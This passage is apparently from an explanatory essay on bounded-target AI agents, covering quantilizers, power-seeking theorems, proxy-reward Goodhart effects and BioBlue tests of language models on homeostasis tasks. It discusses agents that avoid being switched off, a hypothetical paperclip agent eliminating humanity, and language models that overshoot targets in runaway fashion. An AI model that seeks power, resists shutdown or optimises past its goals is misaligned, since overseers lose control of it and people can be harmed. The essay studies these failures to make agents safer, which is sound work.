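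Limiting the divergence from a default policy is a much weaker safeguard than quantilizing. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of a trusted distribution always has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. If the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, the quantilizer causes one at most ten times in a million, whereas another agent with the same divergence could cause one in about 20% of runs. This is because the divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while the quantilizer limits every ratio.

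MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of *γ*, and that they do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the bound applies to each decision separately. If an agent quantilizes six decisions in a row, choosing from the top tenth each time, a disastrous sequence of actions could be up to a million times as likely as under *γ*. To avoid this, the agent could quantilize over whole policies, but Heitzig argues that this may be intractable in complex environments that require many steps.

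### Do moderate targets prevent power-seeking?

Power is an unmeasured quantity that particularly worries AI safety researchers. An agent that controls more resources, or can't be switched off, can bring about more outcomes, which helps with many goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that this tendency extends well beyond maximizers, so choosing an interior target may not prevent it.

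One example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Surviving counts as power because it leaves more endings available. Suppose the three endings have scores of 10, 5 and 0. In four of the six ways to assign these scores, a fruit gets the 10, so a maximizer survives in two thirds of the assignments.

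The argument requires only that we can redirect the agent by rearranging the scores, not that the agent maximizes. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever it favours the smaller set of outcomes, suitable rearrangements make it favour the larger one. If each case has *n* such rearrangements, and all of them are distinct, then at least *n* times as many score assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

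An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies this to satisficers and to quantilizers with a uniform distribution. For example, a satisficer that accepts any score of at least 7 also picks a fruit in four of the six cases. In a blog post on the same subject, Turner claims that no clever rule based on expected utility can avoid this tendency, not even one that accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, which looks very much like an aspiration. In Pac-Man, an agent that looks for an ending with a score of exactly 5 finds it at a fruit in four of the six cases.

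When a reader of the SatisfIA posts raised this objection, Heitzig replied that he couldn't find a formal proof of Turner's broadest claim. The argument seemed to him to count policies as if the agent chose among them uniformly at random, whereas his agents would use explicit safety criteria. He is only partly right. The appendix contains a theorem about rules that depend only on expected utility, including maximizers, which don't choose uniformly. But the theorem doesn't apply to planners that also use other criteria, such as disordering potential.

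Whether such a planner favours power less depends partly on its target. Suppose a safety criterion prefers the ending in which the ghost eats Pac-Man, as it might if the ghost represented a human operator switching the agent off. The agent may randomise between endings as long as its expected score meets the target. The table shows the highest probability it can give to being eaten.

| Score for being eaten | Target 10 | Target 9 | Target 5 |
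|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each row covers two of the six assignments. With a target of 10, the agent is a maximizer and the criterion has no effect. With a target of 9, survival is still more likely than not in four of the six assignments. With a target of 5, the agent can always give the ghost a probability of at least a half, so the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe disappears.

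If the target is a fraction *f* of the way from the lowest score to the highest, the agent can give any chosen ending a probability of at least *f* or 1 − *f*, whichever is smaller, no matter how many other endings there are. A satisficer that chooses at random has no such guarantee, since its chance of picking a particular ending may shrink as the number of acceptable endings grows.

This only works if the criterion disfavours power. If some stage of the search prefers survival, perhaps because longer plans look more thorough, an agent with a target of 5 can avoid the ghost in all six cases. Heitzig says the project is investigating measures of power for this purpose, such as the number of states an agent can reach. Counting these states may be intractable, but he thinks an approximation might be good enough.

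Heitzig also concedes that unsafe ways to fulfil a goal may be too common for an agent to safely choose among all the ways uniformly at random. This is hard to reconcile with his project's intuition that random actions are unlikely to be harmful, but it helps to distinguish, as Turner and Tadepalli do, between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that starts in a small room, a player who presses random buttons is unlikely to get far. But an agent that picks a random final screen and works out how to reach it will almost always have to leave the room, because far more screens are possible outside it.

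An aspiration-based agent may choose its individual actions at random, but it keeps correcting its course to hit the target. If ordinary behaviour would often hit the target anyway, most random ways of hitting it should be ordinary too. If the target is hard to hit, every successful policy has to include the steps that success requires, which may include gaining power.

The counting argument treats every rearrangement of the scores as equally relevant, although a designer would consider only a few of them. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

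Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't show what the argument for catastrophic risk needs, which is that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Showing that power would help agents achieve many goals isn't enough. Thorstad compares this to robbing a bank. Most people could use the money, but they don't rob banks even when they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare.

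This comparison offers little reassurance about the planner of Dima and colleagues, which considers only what its designers put into the aspiration set and the secondary criteria, and has no other values to restrain it. The part about degree is still relevant, because a modest task usually requires little power. Hardly any of the ways to buy ten pieces of fruit involve disempowering humanity, and a mild preference for ordinary behaviour would probably be enough to avoid the few that do.

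Some targets inside the feasible region are still enormous. The same reader objected that an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still eliminate humanity to stop people from interfering with its plans. Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem and says that an agent should refuse such a task, since the task would probably interfere with other people's goals. He suggests that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

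## What have experiments shown?

The most direct test of placement would be to give one agent targets ranging from the middle of the feasible region to its edge, and measure the unintended damage it does under each target. The experiments that come closest vary something else, such as the number of metrics, the learning rule or the pressure to optimize. The orchard's 14-apple week is a calculation, and the gridworld video shows a single run.

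### Counting the tries

In the ten-step tree simulations mentioned earlier, Dima and colleagues found the reference policies in fewer than 2*d* + 1 tries on average. The agent had two actions in every state, each with two possible successor states, so a run could end in any of 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) ways. Every step changed each metric by a random amount between 0 and 1. They regard two actions per state as a hard case, because the search often can't find a policy in exactly the target direction.

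The figure 2*d* + 1 comes from a 1962 result in geometric probability. If the policies' totals lay in random directions from the target, the probability that *k* of them had not yet enclosed it would be

2<sup>1 − *k*</sup> × (the sum of the first *d* binomial coefficients of *k* − 1).

With two metrics, three random directions enclose the target a quarter of the time, and four enclose it half the time. Enclosing it takes five directions on average.

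The target was always 5 in every metric. Each step adds 0.5 to each metric on average, so an agent that picks its actions at random also totals 5 on average across such environments. The simulations therefore tested only one, roughly central, placement. A target near the boundary might take longer to enclose, because few policies lie beyond it. With one metric, if only 1% of policies exceed the target, a random search needs about 100 tries to find a policy on each side, compared with three for a target in the middle. The planner searches for a policy on whichever side is still missing, so it should need far fewer tries, but we can't tell how many fewer from simulations with a fixed target.

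The search also stops as soon as the reference simplex contains the target, even if the target is only just inside. The number of tries doesn't measure how close the target is to the simplex's edge, although that distance affects how freely the agent can choose its next action.

The simulations suggest that the number of tries the method needs depends on the number of metrics rather than on the permitted error, though the trees were small and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Each try requires a full pass of planning, or of training if the agent has to learn. Dima and colleagues compare this with an earlier reinforcement learning method for convex targets, in which halving the permitted error can quadruple the number of passes.

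### Learning to hit a target

The planner needs a model of its environment. In the 2023 internship that preceded SatisfIA, participants tried to do without one by teaching agents to hit a target through trial and error. The agent received a single metric as its reward.

The starting point was Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the return *Q*(*s*, *a*) that it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

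*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the next state, and *γ* is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. A deep Q-network does the same with a neural network instead of a table.

The first variant replaced the maximum with the value set by the fixed share *λ* described earlier, where 0 means minimizing and 1 means maximizing. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every *λ*. In the experiments, the effect of *λ* on the return depended on the task:

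- In an iterated bandit task, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and its choice affects only the reward, the return rose in proportion to *λ*.
- In a boat-racing task, the relationship looked quadratic.
- In an empty grid with an exit, it was noisy, and the return dropped at *λ* = 1, where the agent should have been maximizing. The intern blamed an unstable network and had no time to tune it.

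The second variant aimed for the total itself. At each step, the agent randomized between the two actions whose estimated returns were just above and just below the target. It then updated the target with a blend of subtraction and rescaling. The agent performed well only when the blend was close to pure subtraction.

Rescaling needs accurate estimates, and the agent's were too low early in training. A maximizer can tolerate this because it only has to rank the actions correctly. If the highest possible return is 1 and every estimate is half the true value, a maximizer still picks the best action. But an agent with a target of 0.5 estimates that 0.5 is the highest return it can get, so it maximizes and receives 1.

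A similar problem appeared in the internship's bandit task. Even after a correction to the rescaling rule, the agents favoured the maximizing actions early in training, whatever their target. While an agent's estimates are still near zero, every positive target appears out of reach. An agent that underestimates the feasible interval can therefore become a maximizer even if its target is in the middle of the true interval, so a margin helps only if it is larger than the estimation error.

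It is unclear whether targets near the maximum were harder to hit, because the project combined the squared misses of agents with different targets into a single error figure. Underestimation could affect the result in either direction. As the estimates improve, a target of 0.5 comes within the estimated interval sooner than a target of 0.9. But until then, an agent that maximizes by mistake misses the lower target by 0.5 and the higher one by 0.1.

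A third variant used moderate bounds. It first trained two agents with fixed values of *λ*, one low and one high, and used their estimates instead of a minimizer's and a maximizer's. This is a learned version of the moderate reference policies described earlier. In the bandit and boat-racing tasks, both agents had settled on their final policies after 100,000 steps, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction, which hadn't needed the extra training.

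This variant also did poorly in the empty grid. The intern suspected that the two bounding agents had learned about different parts of the grid, because one mostly stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit. Training both on the states that the final agent visits might help, but the internship ended before anyone tried it.

The error figure measures only how far the average return was from the target, so individual runs could be extreme or have serious side effects even when the error is low. The failures aren't conclusive either, because someone new to reinforcement learning did the work in two months. The 2024 paper that followed is about planning with a known model instead. In it, Dima and colleagues say that preliminary results with a single metric suggest learning is viable, and they leave exploring this further to future work.

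### Optimizing an imperfect proxy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined what happens as a policy approaches the boundary of the polytope of occupancy measures, which is different from the boundary of the region of expected totals. They optimized a proxy reward with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward, which they withheld from the agent.

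Suppose an agent says yes or no on each of two days. The proxy gives three points for a yes on the first day and one for a yes on the second. The true reward also gives three points for a yes on the first day, but it subtracts one for a yes on the second. If the agent says yes with probability *x* on the first day and *y* on the second, the expected proxy reward is 3*x* + *y* and the expected true reward is 3*x* − *y*. The possible pairs (*x*, *y*) form a square.

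An agent that starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest goes through these stages:

| Stage | *x* | *y* | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| First contact with the boundary | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Highest proxy | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The true reward rises as long as the agent is inside the square. At the side *x* = 1, the agent can only increase the proxy by raising *y*, which lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward always rises until the agent reaches the first side if the agent starts in the interior and the two rewards, viewed as directions in the polytope, are less than 90 degrees apart. Each time the path turns at a new side, the true reward may begin to fall.

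Experiments have tested how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, walks along a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. Each environment had a random true reward and ten proxies at increasing distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then fell as the proxy was optimized more strongly. In the rest, fully optimizing the proxy gave at least as much true reward as optimizing it less.

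Moving to the boundary was usually harmless in these experiments. However, the 19.3% rate depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for a capable agent with a badly written objective. Small random environments also offer few opportunities for the bizarre plans that worry safety researchers.

Their remedy is to stop early. Let *θ* be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let *φ* be the angle between the proxy and the agent's current direction of movement. The angle between the true reward and that direction is then at most *φ* + *θ*, so the true reward must be rising if *φ* + *θ* is less than 90 degrees. The agent can therefore continue as long as the proxy rises at more than sin *θ* times its fastest possible rate.

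In the example, *θ* is about 37 degrees and sin *θ* is 0.6. The proxy rises at its fastest rate on the way to the boundary, but at only 0.32 times that rate along the side. The agent therefore stops at the corner between these two stretches of its path and keeps a true reward of 2.33.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle *θ* might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer sets *θ* too low, the rule may give no protection.

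These results are weaker evidence for interior targets than they may seem. In theory, the rule doesn't stop the agent inside the polytope, because the proxy rises at its fastest rate until the first contact with the boundary. The agent stops on the boundary, before following it too far. (In the experiments, the policies gave every action some probability, so they always stayed slightly inside.)

The rule also controls the agent's route, while an aspiration fixes only the proxy total. An agent that aims for a proxy total of 3.67 could say yes with probability 0.89 on the first day and always say yes on the second. Its true reward would be 1.67, less than the maximizer gets. An aspiration of 2, in the middle of the feasible interval, allows true rewards from 0 to 2, so the agent can at best match the maximizer. It would need a second metric or a good secondary criterion to do better.

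### Language models with bounded targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bounded targets as plain instructions. They tested the models in ten runs of 100 steps for each task.

In the homeostasis tasks, named after the way organisms keep their internal conditions stable, a variable had a target value and fluctuated at random. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the variable. The model's reward was highest when the variable was at its target and fell as the variable moved away in either direction. Both models largely succeeded with one variable, but with two independent variables, each with a target of 100, they sometimes let one rise far above its target.

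The table shows three of the failed runs, all by GPT-4o mini.

| When the runaway began | First variable at step 100 | Second variable at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 42 | 5 above target | 227 above target |
| Step 67 | 3 above target | 131 above target |
| Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | 3 above target | 10,978 above target |

In the last run, the model handled both variables competently at first. By the end, it was consuming more than 300 units at a time while keeping the first variable close to its target, and its context window was far from full.

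A model in this task can correct a shortfall by consuming more. Once the variable is above the target of 100, however, the best it can do is consume nothing, which is the lowest amount it can choose, and wait for the fluctuations to bring the variable down. An overshoot of 200 is more or less permanent.

The experiment tests whether a model keeps acting on a bounded target described to it. These failures don't bear on Dima and colleagues' guarantee, because their planner recalculates its aspiration at every step and can't lose track of it. A trivial program that consumes exactly the shortfall, if any, would never push a variable past its target. The experiment did not vary the targets' position.

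We also don't know how common the failures were. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta prefer to examine individual runs because averages would hide patterns. For example, failures begin at different steps and may affect either variable. They report that a model usually doesn't recover once a failure begins, although some runs succeeded to the end. They did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, and both models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current systems.

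Another of their tasks had no upper targets. The model could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two goods with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. Its options at each step form a triangle. One corner is harvesting nothing, and the other two are harvesting ten units of a single good. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started near the middle of the long side, then drifted to a corner and stayed there. It finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved performance, but some runs still failed.

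An even split would have produced the same sum of 1,230 units, so an agent that adds the two goods together has no reason to prefer the middle of that side to its ends. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have taught the models to combine objectives in this linear way, and that rewards with diminishing returns might teach them to balance. Another of several hypotheses is that the models copy their own recent actions, in which case a better-placed target wouldn't help much.

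*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces related benchmarks, some with bounded objectives, in which agents move around a grid. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that ongoing comparisons in an extended version of these grids may indicate that language models and standard reinforcement learning algorithms share some weaknesses.
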